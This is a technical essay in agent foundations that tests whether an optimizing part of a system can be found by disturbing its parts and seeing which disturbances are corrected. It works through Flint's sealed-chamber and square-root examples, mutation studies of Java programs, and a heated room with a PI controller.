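# Finding the optimizing part of a system by disturbing its parts and seeing which disturbances are corrected

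## Optimizing systems and the question of which part does the work

An optimizing system moves from a wide range of starting states to a small set of states, and still does so when something disturbs it on the way. A gardener and a hedge together form such a system. The hedge can start in many different shapes, but it ends up in roughly one, and it returns to that shape after a storm breaks some branches. Most people would say that the gardener is the optimizing part and the hedge is the part being optimized. It is harder to say what makes this true, because both are physical things, each affects the other (an overgrown hedge brings the gardener out), and the outcome depends on both.

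One proposed way to find the optimizing part of a system is to disturb the parts one at a time and see which disturbances the system corrects. For example, a gardener will trim a damaged hedge back into shape, but if the gardener breaks an arm, the hedge grows wild. The proposal counts the hedge as the optimized part because the system corrects disturbances to it, and the gardener as the optimizing part because disturbing the gardener stops the system from reaching its usual outcome.

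The proposal belongs to the theory of agency, or agent foundations, which studies what makes something an agent and how to recognize one from its behavior or construction. The field has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system. In *Defining optimization*, the research group Dovetail lists finding one among its core problems and observes that people tend to feel they know optimization when they see it. The idea of telling the parts apart by disturbing them and most of the vocabulary come from Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020).

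### The house in the sealed chamber

Flint imagines a building crew in a completely closed chamber with food, sleeping quarters, lighting, power, construction materials, a blueprint and incentives to build. If nobody interferes, the chamber will eventually contain a house that matches the blueprint. Suppose someone comes in at night, removes some of the walls and moves the materials. The next day the crew finds the materials, puts up new walls and carries on, and the chamber still ends up with the same house.

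A state of the system is a complete arrangement of everything in the chamber, including the people. The target is the small set of states that the system tends to reach, here those in which the materials form a house of the right design. The basin of attraction is the set of all states from which the system reaches the target, here roughly every arrangement of able-bodied workers and usable materials. A disturbance is a change made to the system while it is running, such as removing the walls, and the system corrects a disturbance if it still reaches the target.

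Let f be the rule that takes each state of the system to the next, T the target and B the basin, with T much smaller than B. From any state x in B, the sequence x, f(x), f(f(x)) and so on eventually enters T and stays there. If a disturbance moves the system to another state x′, the system corrects the disturbance exactly when x′ is also in B.

A simplified version of the chamber, which is not in the essay, illustrates the sizes involved. Suppose the blueprint calls for 100 wall panels, each either in place or missing, and the crew puts up ten missing panels a day. The panels allow 2^100 arrangements, about 1.27 × 10^30, and only one is the finished house. Starting from an empty site, the crew finishes on day ten. If an intruder removes 30 panels during the night after day six, the count drops from 60 to 30, and the crew still finishes the same house, but on day thirteen.

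Every basin has limits. Flint points out that a thorough enough scrambling of the chamber leaves no living humans or no usable materials in it, and the system then no longer tends toward any small set of states. Any closed system also eventually uses up its power source and decays. He suggests either assuming an outside supply of power or requiring only that the system reach its target by a stated time. Whether a disturbance counts as corrected can depend on the time chosen. For example, a crew with food for twelve days finishes the 100 panels if nobody disturbs it, but fails after the night visit.

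The essay also describes systems that do not qualify. Daniel Filan had objected that earlier definitions would count a bottle cap as an optimizer, because it confines the water to a small region. Under Flint's definition, a capped bottle is not an optimizing system, because the target and the basin are the same set of states, those with the water inside, and a molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. Billiard balls come to rest, but if a player moves one while it is rolling, they come to rest somewhere else. If something pushes a satellite, it stays in its new orbit.

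Flint's definition treats the workers in the chamber as part of the arrangement of matter, just as the planks are. He explicitly does not presuppose "some engine or agent or mind performing optimization" apart from the thing that it optimizes. A growing tree is also an optimizing system, and so is a computer that calculates the square root of two by repeated small corrections. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley is one too, though a weak one.

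An earlier, well-known definition, from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), starts with an agent's preferences. It takes the fraction of all possible outcomes that the agent would rank at least as high as the actual one, and measures optimization in bits as the base-two logarithm of that fraction's reciprocal. For an agent who wants the finished house above all else, the house of 100 panels scores 100 bits. It would score the same if the crew had left for good the evening before and nobody remained to replace a missing wall. The crew's absence matters to Flint, who looks at what the system does after a disturbance. Yudkowsky also remarks, however, that talk of optimization is useful when we can disturb a system, lose track of its intermediate steps and still predict a narrow final outcome.

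### Three measures, and why the parts matter

Flint proposes comparing optimizing systems by three measures. Robustness is the number of ways one can disturb the system, and how strongly, before it stops tending toward its target. Duality is the extent to which one can identify one subset of the system that does the optimizing and another that undergoes it, which he calls the "engine" and the "object" of optimization. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target while leaving it an optimizing system. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (Krakovna and Kumar, 2021) examines robustness and retargetability in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Duality raises the question of whether a system that reliably reaches its target has a part that does the optimizing, and how one would find out.

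The most obvious reason to identify which part of a system does the optimizing is to predict what will happen if a part is removed. Flint compares a ball in a valley with the same ball and valley plus a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. On a clear slope, the ball would reach the bottom even without the robot, because gravity is enough. If a barrier blocks the slope, the ball reaches the bottom only if the robot lifts it over. Someone who knows only that the whole system tends toward the bottom of the valley cannot predict in which case removing the robot would matter. They also need to know what the robot contributes, and against which obstacles.

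The distinction also matters for control. Rearranging the walls won't make the chamber produce a house with a different floor plan, because the crew will put them back. Changing the blueprint works, and it takes far less effort. Flint observes that in the valley, flipping a sign in the robot's code might be enough to make the robot carry the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest. He suggests that such changes, which change a system's target without making the system less reliable, may point toward something like the concept of an agent.

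Flint treats agents as a narrower class than optimizing systems, one that includes a robot with the goal of moving a ball but excludes a tree. The difference is plausibly that the robot is a separate part that acts on the rest of the system. If so, the class of agents is only as clearly defined as the procedure for finding such a part.

Flint doubts that the search will always succeed. In his view, a tree does not divide into an optimizing part and an optimized part, and it is a mistake to ask whether a person's liver is an optimizer of that person's income, even if the liver is necessary. He compares such questions to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting, and he recommends asking only whether the whole system is an optimizing system. His doubts are a good reason for caution but not for giving up on the question, because he also accepts that a system in which a robot moves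 a vase does divide into two parts, with the robot as the one that optimizes. An exact test should clearly identify the robot as the optimizing part, and it should fail recognizably on the tree.

### The attractor objection

Vanessa Kosoy, who has her own formal definition of intelligence, wrote a long critical review beneath the essay. She first objects that the essay's definition is not new. Dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of states that change by a rule, has long had the concept of an attractor, which is a set of states that a system tends toward from a wide variety of starting conditions and stays near after a slight disturbance. Kosoy argues that an optimizing system is a system with an attractor. She adds that the words "despite perturbations" are redundant, because a system still in its basin after a disturbance will, by the definition of a basin, reach the target.

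Flint had conceded the connection near the start of the essay and again near its end. He had wondered whether the theory covers systems that converge along some dimensions but not others. Kosoy answers that this is standard, and that such an attractor is a submanifold, for instance a curve or a surface in the space of states. The essay also wrongly gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, which is an attractor in the form of a repeating loop. A satellite does not return to its old orbit after a push, which is why Flint had excluded it from the optimizing systems.

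The charge of redundancy is correct for the definition as Flint intends it. He counts everything physical as part of the state, including the memory cells that hold the robot's code, so every disturbance moves the system from one state to another, and the only question is whether the new state lies in B. Most people who analyze a system use a smaller model. They might treat the panels as the state and the crew's working habits as the fixed rule f. In such a model one can also disturb the rule, and a basin worked out under the old rule then no longer determines what will happen.

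The mathematics of attractors and basins already exists for claims about whole systems, so there is no need to reinvent it. But an attractor and its basin are sets of whole states, and they don't identify the system's parts. In the example of the 100 panels, let w be the number of panels in place and c the number of workers, and suppose that any crew of at least one person eventually finishes the house. The basin then contains every state in which c is 1 or more, whatever the value of w, and excludes the states with no workers and an unfinished house. A mathematician can draw that region without asking whether the workers or the panels do the building. One could also describe the same region by the sum w + c and the difference w − c. The attractor and basin would not change, but a disturbance to the sum alone would alter both the number of panels and the number of workers. Whoever studies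 the system has to supply the division into crew and panels, and any verdict about the optimizing part is relative to that division.

Kelso (2016) goes further, holding that patterns in self-organizing systems arise solely from the dynamics and that no "homunculus-like agent or program inside" is responsible for them. That may well be right about the systems he has in mind, but it does not hold for every system with an attractor. The sealed chamber has an attractor and also contains people who are following a blueprint. A system with an attractor may or may not contain an optimizing part. Similarly, the Dovetail group accepts that attractors represent optimizers, even very simple and unimpressive ones, and describes agents as the more interesting class.

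Kosoy's other main complaint is that the definition leaves out learning. For her, agency is optimization plus learning, so an agent can steer any world in a class toward an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in. She is concerned with risks from AI, and objects that a concept without learning would group them with pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different remedies. She would also rather grade states by a utility function than sort them into those inside and outside the target.

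Given the point about learning, the optimizing part of a system need not be an agent. Suppose a crew can build one house from one blueprint on level ground but would be helpless on a slope. It could still be the optimizing part of its own chamber, and a disturbance test might well identify it as such. To learn whether the crew is an agent in Kosoy's sense, one would have to move it to other sites and see what it can build there.

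## The criterion: one part's disturbances are corrected, the other's are not

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint describes a "2020s-era robot" that moves a vase around. The robot may cope with a wide variety of changes to the vase and its surroundings, but many small changes to the robot itself would leave it inert. Flint writes that highly dualistic systems in general "may be robust to perturbations of the object of optimization, but brittle" when something disturbs the engine. Similarly, a self-driving car may still reach its destination if someone moves it to another position on the road, but not if someone alters the memory registers that hold critical code.

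Flint says such systems *may* show this, and he ties it to the robots of a particular decade. He doesn't use it as a definition, and fragility alone is not enough for him. Microscopic changes to a tree's DNA can disable the tree, but he declines to call the DNA an engine of optimization, partly because it does nothing without the rest of the cell.

The asymmetry criterion is a stronger reading of the same passage that turns the pattern into a rule for finding the optimizing part. Flint describes how a system that plainly divides into robot and vase tends to behave, while someone applying the criterion infers the division from the behavior. If that inference were reliable, an investigator could make it even without knowing what the parts were for.

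### Stating it exactly

Write the state of the system as a pair (a, b), where a describes part A and b describes part B, and the two parts together make up the whole system. As before, f is the rule that takes each state to the next, and T is the target. An investigator has to choose three more things: a deadline of N steps, a set D_A of changes to a that leave b alone, and a set D_B of changes to b that leave a alone. The system runs undisturbed up to some moment, the investigator makes one change, and the system runs on. Then

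r_A = (changes in D_A after which the system reaches T within N steps) / (all changes in D_A),

and r_B is the same share for D_B. If there are infinitely many possible changes, the investigator also has to decide how likely each one is, and the shares become probabilities.

A is the optimizing part, and B the optimized part, when r_B is near 1 and r_A is near 0. Suppose that someone pushes the vase aside 20 times and the robot puts it back 19 times, whereas the robot still finishes its task after only one of 20 cut wires. Then r_B is 0.95 and r_A is 0.05, and the robot is the optimizing part. With two shares there are four possible outcomes:

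| | r_A near 0 | r_A near 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **r_B near 1** | A is the optimizing part (A a robot, B a vase) | No verdict: the system tolerates disturbances to both parts (the trunk and the branches of a tree that regrows either) |
| **r_B near 0** | No verdict: the system tolerates disturbances to neither part (two billiard balls in motion) | B is the optimizing part (A a vase, B a robot) |

How close counts as "near" is a convention. One could also report the difference r_B − r_A, which ranges from −1 to 1, as a measure of the asymmetry.

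The investigator should describe the target T by the condition of the vase alone. If T includes only states in which the vase is in place and the robot works, every broken wire counts as a failure, even if the vase arrives.

The two sets of changes also have to be comparable in size. If the investigator moves the vase a meter and hits the robot with a sledgehammer, r_B will be near 1 and r_A near 0, but a sledgehammer would stop most things from working, whether they steer or not. If the investigator smashes the vase and flips one unimportant bit in the robot's memory, the test will identify the vase as the optimizing part. The kind of change matters too. Flint's ball in a valley rolls back to the bottom if someone moves it, but not if someone turns it into a cube.

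A flipped bit and a one-meter displacement have no common unit, so how fragile the robot looks depends on how we compare them. The flip is physically tiny, which makes the robot look fragile. But it is also the largest change a bit can undergo, while a meter is a modest distance for a vase.

### Shares measured in ten programs

Comparison is easier in a computer program, where one can make the same kind of change at many locations. Danglot, Preux and colleagues did this in *Correctness Attraction* (2016) for ten Java programs of 42 to 568 lines. In each run, they changed one value once, either by adding 1 to an integer or by switching a true/false value, and checked whether the final output was fully correct. They repeated this for every integer and true/false location, at every moment the program used it, over a fixed set of inputs. Of the 2,917,701 disturbed runs, 67.76% still gave a correct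 output.

They also computed the share for each location separately, which is the same kind of quantity as r_A and r_B. In a sorting program with 41 integer locations, the share was 0% at three locations and 100% at 19. The parts of one small program can therefore differ as much as the criterion requires.

These results count against Flint's claim that most computer code is not robust to changes in its data while it runs, and that the program for the square root of 2 is an unusual exception. But Flint has in mind overwriting a variable with an arbitrary value, and adding 1 is about the smallest change possible. In a program that computes MD5 hashes (short fingerprints of a text), Danglot and colleagues found an integer where a later rounding step removed a change of 1, but adding 200 would have made the output wrong. The ten programs are also short, and the experimenters chose them partly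 because it is possible to check their outputs completely.

One of the ten programs finds the roots of polynomials by repeatedly improving an estimate. It gave correct roots in 90% of the runs with a changed integer and in 84% of those with a switched true/false value. The estimate in such a program is normally a fractional number, so the changes were presumably made to the counters, array positions and decisions in the machinery that improves it. On the strong reading of the criterion, that machinery should be the fragile part, but the program still gave correct roots after most of these small disturbances.

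The output can be correct even when nothing repaired the damage. In a compression program, adding 1 to the size of a table created a spare slot that the program never used. In the sorting program, one of the changed values set the number that the program sorted the others around, and any choice would have worked. The shares r_A and r_B depend only on whether the system reached the target, so they count harmless changes like these together with real repairs.

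### The square root of 2

*The ground of optimization* includes a program short enough to analyze completely. It keeps a current estimate x, which starts at 1, and repeatedly moves it downhill on the function (x² − 2)². The slope of that function is 4x(x² − 2), and the program subtracts 0.001 times the slope at each step. It stops when the slope is smaller than 10⁻⁸ in either direction. Flint notes that one can overwrite the estimate during the run and the program will still arrive at the square root of 2. He does not work out the limits of this tolerance, but they follow from the update rule:

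next x = x − 0.001 · 4x(x² − 2) = x(1.008 − 0.004x²).

Near the answer, x = √2 + e, where e is a small error. The slope there is about 16e, so each step shrinks the error by about 0.016e, or 1.6%. The program stops after about 1,300 steps, when the error is below about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the target is best treated as a very narrow interval around √2.

Now suppose someone overwrites the estimate with a value x between 0 and about 15.9, the point where x² reaches 252. The next step gives a value between 0 and about 6.2, and from there the estimate moves steadily toward √2. For example, an estimate of 10 becomes 6.08, then 5.23, then 4.70. The program therefore corrects every overwrite in this range, except values within about a billionth of zero. At exactly 0 the slope is 0, so the program stops and returns 0.

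Larger values overshoot. From 20, the estimate jumps to −11.84, then to −5.30, and converges to −√2. From 22, it jumps to −20.4, then to 13.5, and after these two sign changes converges to √2. If the estimate is set above √502, about 22.4, each step takes it further from zero and it diverges.

Not every initial estimate works for this program, although Flint says that any number will do. Starting at −1 leads to minus the square root of 2 instead of the positive root. If the target included both roots, almost every starting value between −22.4 and 22.4 would lead to it.

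The program also works only for some step sizes. With a constant step size s, each step multiplies the error near √2 by 1 − 16s. The error shrinks if that factor is between −1 and 1, so the estimate still converges from nearby with any step size between 0 and 0.125. Raising the step size from 0.001 to 0.0625 makes the program much faster, and the estimate goes from 1 to 1.25, 1.387, 1.4134 and 1.41421. At 0.13, the estimate eventually alternates between about 1.255 and 1.532 forever. Reversing the sign of the original step size makes the error near √2 grow by 1.6% a step. An estimate above √2 then grows toward infinity, and a positive one below √2 falls toward 0.

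Changing one of these numbers can also change the safe range of the other. At a step size of 0.0625, the safe range for the estimate ends at about 2.45 instead of 15.9.

The loop also has variables for the function's height and slope. The program computes the height at each step but never uses it, so overwriting it has no effect. The program recomputes the slope at each step, so a wrong slope usually causes only a temporary error. For example, if the estimate is 1.2 and someone replaces the slope with 1,000, the estimate drops to 0.2 and then climbs back. But if someone replaces the slope with 0 just before the program checks whether to stop, it halts with the wrong answer. Unlike the other variables, the step size is never rewritten by the loop, so a single overwrite lasts for the rest of the run.

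### One program, four verdicts

Both parts of the program have a tolerance, so whether they look different depends on which disturbances we apply. Let A be the step size and B the estimate. Suppose the estimate has reached 1.41, the change comes at the start of a step, and the deadline is 100,000 steps later. The table compares four kinds of change, each applied in the same way to A and to B.

| Change to the number | Estimate (r_B) | Step size (r_A) | Verdict |
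|---|---|---|---|
| Replace it with a random number between 0 and 15 | 100% | 0.8% | The step size is the optimizing part |
| Flip one of its 64 bits | 89% | 86% | None: both tolerant |
| Randomize all 64 bits | 0.8% | 0.3% | None: both fragile |
| Multiply it by a factor between 20 and 100 | 0% | 100% | The estimate is the optimizing part |

A random number between 0 and 15 is always a safe estimate, but it is a safe step size only if it is below 0.125. Single bit flips are mostly harmless because 52 of the 64 bits only encode the digits, and flipping one of those changes the number by less than a factor of 2. The failures come from the other 12 bits, which hold the sign and the exponent. Seven of these bits cause failure when flipped in the estimate, and nine when flipped in the step size. If all 64 bits are random, the result is usually negative, enormous or vanishingly small, and the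 program fails whether that result replaces the estimate or the step size. Multiplying by 20 to 100 raises the estimate above 22.4 but leaves the step size between 0.02 and 0.1, where the program works well.

The last verdict is absurd, because the estimate is what the program optimizes. It arises partly because the chosen factors happen to fall between the two tolerances. But the favorable verdict also depends on a convenient range, since 15 is an ordinary value for the estimate but 15,000 times the usual step size. Treating both numbers "equally" can mean adding the same amount, multiplying by the same factor or flipping the same number of bits, and these are not equivalent.

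The step size is also a poor stand-in for the whole optimizing part, because it mostly affects how fast the estimate moves. The formula for the slope, 4x(x² − 2), determines where it ends up. There are 24 ways to replace one of the formula's three digits with another digit from 1 to 9. Eight of them change the 4, which has the same effect as changing the step size, and the estimate still reaches √2. The other 16 lead somewhere else, for instance to the square root of 3 or the cube root of 2. There are also 24 ways to replace one digit of the estimate, 1.41, and the program corrects every one. With these disturbances r_B is 100% and r_A is 33%.

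The asymmetry is in the expected direction, but the values are far from 1 and 0. The result also shows that a low r_A can mean two things, because after those 16 edits the program converges as reliably as before, but to a different number.

### The argument behind the criterion

The criterion owes much of its appeal to a short argument that nobody needs numbers to follow:

1. If a system corrects disturbances, it contains a mechanism that does the correcting.
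2. Damage to that mechanism stops the correction.
3. So a part whose damage stops the correction contains the mechanism.
4. And a part whose disturbances the system corrects does not contain it.

The claim that correction needs a mechanism is acceptable if "mechanism" is broad enough to include the slope of a valley, and if we ignore disturbances that never mattered, such as changes to the spare slot in the compression program. The claim that damage stops the correction is false if "damage" means any change at all, because the program for the square root of 2 still works with ten times the step size. If "damage" means a change that disables the mechanism, the claim is true by definition, but then an investigator who has disturbed a part doesn't yet know whether they have damaged the mechanism.

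Even with the second meaning, the two conclusions do not follow. Disabling the mechanism stops the correction, but other changes can stop it too. Unplugging the computer does, although the plug does not steer the estimate. A change inside the program can have the same effect. If someone raises the stopping threshold from 10⁻⁸ to 5 before the first step, the program halts at once and returns 1, although the threshold never pushes the estimate up or down. A part can be necessary for correction without containing the mechanism, just as a person needs a liver to earn an income, although the liver does not produce the income.

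The claim about parts whose disturbances the system corrects fails for a different reason. If correction continues after a disturbance, that disturbance did not disable the mechanism, but the mechanism may still be in the disturbed part. The disturbance may have been too small to disable it, as with a tenfold increase in step size, or the part may have a spare. Two parts may also each contain a mechanism that repairs the other, and the argument would then wrongly conclude that neither contains one.

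Saying that one part "contains" the mechanism also assumes that the mechanism lies entirely in that part. In the program, the formula turns the estimate into a slope, and the slope changes the estimate, so every step of the correction involves both. It is still natural to assign the mechanism to the formula, because the formula stays fixed while the estimate moves, but that reason is not part of the argument.

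The inference is valid if we also assume that the mechanism lies entirely in A or entirely in B, that correction depends on nothing else the investigator disturbs, and that every disturbance to the part with the mechanism disables it. The mechanism must then be in the part whose disturbance stops the correction, and cannot be in a part whose disturbances the system corrects. A simple robot moving a vase may come close to meeting these conditions if the investigator cuts the wires to its processor and leaves its battery alone. But the investigator must already know a good deal about how the robot works to identify those wires.

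## Brief disturbances and lasting changes

Moving a vase and cutting a robot's wire are different kinds of disturbance, regardless of size. After someone moves the vase, everything still works by the same rules, but the wire stays cut, which changes how the robot works. Most of the examples in *The ground of optimization* compare a brief disturbance, such as moving a vase or car, with a lasting one, such as altering program code. The robot may therefore look fragile partly because the damage to it was lasting.

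### Pulses and presses

Ecologists call a single event, such as a fire, a pulse and a sustained change, such as a chronic drought, a press. Bender, Case and Gilpin introduced these terms in *Perturbation Experiments in Community Ecology* (1984). *Co‐adaptation impacts the robustness of predator–prey dynamics against perturbations* (Raatz, van Velzen and Gaedke, 2019) defines a pulse as an instantaneous change in one or more state variables and a press as a permanent change in a parameter. These definitions fit any system with a mathematical model.

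Let the rule be f(x, p), where x is the state and p is the list of constants. A pulse replaces x with x′ once and leaves p unchanged. A press, or lasting change, replaces p with p′ and keeps it there.

*Transient dynamics and nonlinear fitness* (Jaggi, Tuljapurkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that ecologists expect a population to return to its previous stable state after a brief disturbance, called a pulse, but expect a sustained disturbance, called a press, to change the stable state itself. In the experiment reported in *Transient recovery dynamics of a predator–prey system under press and pulse disturbances*, the prey settled at a higher level during a press than in the undisturbed cultures, stayed there for two days after the press ended, and then returned to the old level.

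Control theory similarly distinguishes stability from robustness, whereas Flint uses "robustness" for both. *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (Proverbio, Katz and Giordano, 2025) traces the classical notion of stability to Lyapunov's 1892 work on systems that start near a resting point. Robustness means that a property persists even though the parameters are uncertain, within bounds that the engineer sets in advance.

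### A room with a heater

A heated room is simple enough for us to calculate its response to both kinds of disturbance. Let T be the temperature in degrees Celsius, T_out the temperature outside, and I a running total that the controller keeps. With time in hours,

dT/dt = −0.1(T − T_out) + I + 0.4(20 − T)

dI/dt = 0.06(20 − T)

The term −0.1(T − T_out) is the heat lost through the walls, which cools the room each hour by a tenth of the difference between the inside and outside temperatures. The other two terms in the first equation are the heater's output. The term 0.4(20 − T) is its response to the present error, adding 0.4 degrees per hour for every degree the room is too cold. The total I supplies a steady amount of heat that depends on past errors. It grows while the room is colder than 20 degrees and shrinks while the room is warmer.

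Engineers call this a proportional-integral (PI) controller, and the desired temperature of 20 is its set-point. The design is very common. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) mentions a survey of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, in which 94.4% of the controllers were PI.

If the air outside is at 0 degrees, the room rests at T = 20 and I = 2, because the walls then lose 2 degrees per hour and the total I supplies the same amount. For the asymmetry criterion, part A is the controller, with the total I and the constants 20, 0.4 and 0.06. Part B is the room, with the temperature T and the constants 0.1 and T_out.

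Suppose someone briefly opens the windows and cools the room by 5 degrees. The heater immediately adds 2 degrees per hour more than before, and the colder room loses less heat through its walls, so the temperature rises by 2.5 degrees per hour at first. It reaches 20 degrees after about four hours. By then the total has grown to 2.44, which is more than the room needs, so the temperature overshoots by 0.7 degrees before it settles.

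Now suppose someone adds 1 to the total instead. The heater delivers too much heat, and after about four hours the room is 1.5 degrees too warm. The total shrinks the whole time, until it is back at 2 and the room is back at 20 degrees.

The system corrects both pulses in about the same time. The room's temperature stays within a tenth of a degree of 20 after 22.1 hours in the first case and 22.5 hours in the second. A pulse test therefore does not distinguish the room from the controller.

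### Why pulses do not separate the parts

This result does not depend on the numbers. Let e = T − 20 and j = I − 2 be the distances from the resting point. The equations become

de/dt = −0.5e + j

dj/dt = −0.06e

and their solutions are mixtures of terms of the form exp(λt), where λ satisfies λ² + 0.5λ + 0.06 = 0. The two roots are −0.2 and −0.3. Cooling the room by 5 degrees gives e = 10 exp(−0.2t) − 15 exp(−0.3t), and adding 1 to the total gives e = 10 exp(−0.2t) − 10 exp(−0.3t). Only the multipliers differ. The two rates of decay belong to the loop as a whole, and the coefficient 0.5 is itself a sum of the walls' 0.1 and the controller's 0.4.

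The same holds for any stable linear loop, however many states it has. A loop is linear if every rate of change is a weighted sum of the distances from rest, and it is stable if every λ has a negative real part. Every term in every solution then dies out, whichever state the pulse changed. Given enough time, the shares r_A and r_B are both 100%, so the criterion cannot distinguish A from B.

The size of the pulse makes no difference either, because doubling the pulse doubles the response but doesn't change how long it takes to fade to a given fraction of its peak. Adding 1,000 to the total would make the room 1,481 degrees too warm, and the model would still bring it back. In real systems, a large pulse can push the system out of its basin of attraction. The shares can then differ because of where the basin ends in each direction, as with the estimate and the step size in the program for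 the square root of 2.

A short deadline can also produce a difference. If the room has to be within a tenth of a degree after 22.3 hours, it passes after the cooling and fails after the addition to the total. If the investigator had cooled the room by 6 degrees instead of 5, it would fail after the cooling too. The result then depends on the sizes the investigator happened to choose.

The sum of the temperature errors after a pulse depends on which part was disturbed, but the shares r_A and r_B don't measure this sum. After the room is cooled, the later overshoot cancels the earlier shortfall, so the errors add up to zero. After the addition to the total, they add up to 16.7 degree-hours of excess warmth. This is because the total changes only through temperature errors. In the first case it ends where it began, so the errors must cancel. In the second it has to lose 1, which at 0.06 per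 degree-hour takes 1/0.06 = 16.7 degree-hours.

### Lasting changes bring the asymmetry back

The table shows where the system settles after six lasting changes, each made on its own while the room is at rest.

| Lasting change | Part | Final temperature | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside air at −10 instead of 0 | Room | 20 | 3 |
| Walls leak three times as much | Room | 20 | 6 |
| 0.4 becomes 0.2 | Controller | 20 | 2 |
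| 0.06 becomes 0.12 | Controller | 20 | 2 |
| Set-point of 25 instead of 20 | Controller | 25 | 2.5 |
| 0.06 becomes −0.06 | Controller | Runs away | Runs away |

The system corrects both changes to the room. When the outside air drops to −10, the temperature falls to 18.5 in about four hours and then recovers. This is exactly the response to adding 1 to the total, but in the opposite direction, because the total of 2 is 1 too low for the colder weather. With leaky walls, the room cools to 15.3 and takes almost two days to return to within a tenth of a degree of its original temperature.

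Changes to the controller can have worse consequences. With a set-point of 25, the room settles at 25. Reversing the sign of 0.06 makes the total grow while the room is too warm, so each error adds to the next. A room that starts a tenth of a degree too warm is ten degrees too warm in less than three days. If the heater can deliver between 0 and 5 degrees per hour, it eventually stays at one of these limits, and the room ends up at either 0 or 50 degrees.

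Åström and Murray give a short proof that changes to the room don't alter its resting temperature, even if the room is not linear. If the system comes to rest, the total must have stopped changing, which happens only when T equals the set-point. The walls and the weather affect only how large the total has to be. Boyd's *Integral action* makes the same point about how strongly the controlled system responds to its input. The strength of this response can change a great deal without moving the resting value, as long as the loop stays stable.

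The proof also explains why the system still reaches its target with the new values of 0.4 and 0.06. In this model, the room still settles at 20 if either number is multiplied by any positive factor. So some lasting changes to the controller do not stop the system from reaching its target. In the table, r_B is 100% and r_A is 50%, and adding more harmless adjustments to the list would bring r_A closer to 100%.

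The number 20 occurs twice in the equations, and the copy next to 0.06 is the only number in the controller that determines the room's final temperature. Changing only that copy to 25 makes the room settle at 25. If only the copy next to 0.4 changes to 25, the total falls to 0 to compensate, and the room still settles at 20.

Jaggi and colleagues treat a press as an unending series of pulses, one in each time step, which allows a more even comparison. If someone adds 0.3 degrees to the room every hour, the total shrinks until the heater delivers that much less, and the temperature averages 20. If someone instead adds 0.3 to the total every hour, the controller can cancel this only by taking 0.3 off the total every hour. That requires a standing error of 0.3/0.06 = 5 degrees, so the temperature averages 25. The system corrects any single addition to either part, but only repeated additions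 to the controller build up into a lasting error. The same figure follows from the 16.7 degree-hours left by a pulse of 1, since 0.3 × 16.7 = 5.

### What the room's verdict depends on

The controller corrects lasting changes to the room only because it keeps a running total. Åström and Murray describe early controllers whose operators set the equivalent of I by hand. If an operator leaves I at 2, the room still returns to 20 after every pulse to its temperature, but it settles at 18 if the outside air drops to −10, and at 14.3 if the walls leak three times as much. Changing 0.4 to 0.2 in the controller still leaves the room at 20. For these three changes r_B is 0% and r_A is 100%, so by the criterion the room is the optimizing part, although the heater's controller still steers it. If the investigator also tries a set-point of 25, which moves the room to 24, r_A drops to 50% and the criterion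 is inconclusive.

Even with a running total, the system can correct a lasting change only if the heater is strong enough. Suppose the heater can deliver at most 5 degrees per hour. That is enough for outside air down to −30, or for walls that leak up to 2.5 times as much as before. Walls that leak three times as much would require 6 degrees per hour, so the room settles at 5/0.3 = 16.7 degrees, where the loss equals 5. If an investigator chose the leak at random between one and four times the original, the system would correct only half of these changes.

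At its limit, the heater no longer responds to the temperature, and Åström and Murray describe the feedback loop as broken. The total still grows, by 0.2 per hour in the leaky room at 16.7 degrees, which engineers call windup. Åström and Murray give the example of a car with cruise control on a hill so steep that full throttle cannot hold its speed. When the car regains its speed, the accumulated total is too large, so the car goes too fast for a while.

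The room behaves the same way when the lasting change ends. If someone repairs the walls after 100 hours, the total has by then reached about 22, but the repaired room needs only 2. The heater stays at full power for another 13 hours, and the room reaches 41 degrees. The room then takes about 20 more hours to return to within a degree of 20. An investigator who looked during this recovery would conclude that repairing the walls had damaged the system.

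### Settings that nothing restores

Whether a disturbance counts as a pulse or a lasting change depends on the model, because one can always include a constant in the state. *Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design* (2020) treats a constant set-point and a constant disturbance each as a state whose rate of change is zero. *A New Approach to Adaptive Nonlinear Regulation* goes further and treats unknown disturbances, target trajectories and constants of the controlled system as unknown starting values of one larger system with a fixed rule.

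The room's set-point, S, can be treated as part of the state by adding the equation dS/dt = 0. Changing S from 20 to 25 is then a pulse, because it changes a state once and leaves the rule alone. The room still ends up at 25. The result about pulses in stable loops does not apply, because S does not return to its old value and the larger system is therefore not stable in the required sense. Flint counts everything physical as part of the state, and so treats every disturbance as a pulse.

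The important difference is therefore whether anything in the system restores the changed quantity. A setting is a state that nothing restores. But being a setting is not enough to identify the optimizing part, because nothing in the room restores the weather either, and the room still ends up at 20 degrees.

| Quantity | Does anything restore it? | Does the final temperature depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
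| Room temperature T | Yes | No |
| Running total I | Yes | No |
| Weather and walls | No | No, while the heater is strong enough |
| The strengths 0.4 and 0.06 | No | No, while they stay positive |
| Set-point | No | Yes |

In this system, the criterion finds the part holding the settings that the target depends on but the system does not restore after a disturbance. The same is true of the program for the square root of 2, where the loop keeps rewriting the estimate but never changes the 2 in the formula.

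The part that holds the setting is useful to find, but it is not quite the same as the part that does the correcting. The running total does much of the correcting, yet changing it once has no lasting effect. If the set-point is on a wall dial that the investigator counts as a separate part, the dial holds the setting that determines the target, although it never heats anything. But if a caretaker turns the dial back to 20 every morning, changing the dial has no lasting effect either, so it is no longer a setting in this sense. The relevant setting is then whatever makes the caretaker prefer 20, and the investigator has to look for it in the caretaker rather than the controller.

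The thermometer poses a similar problem. If it reads 5 degrees too low, the controller compares 20 with T − 5, which has the same effect as a set-point of 25. The textbook chapter *PID Control* derives this equivalence between measurement errors and set-point changes for a simple loop. Most people would count the thermometer as part of the controller, and the criterion gives the same result.

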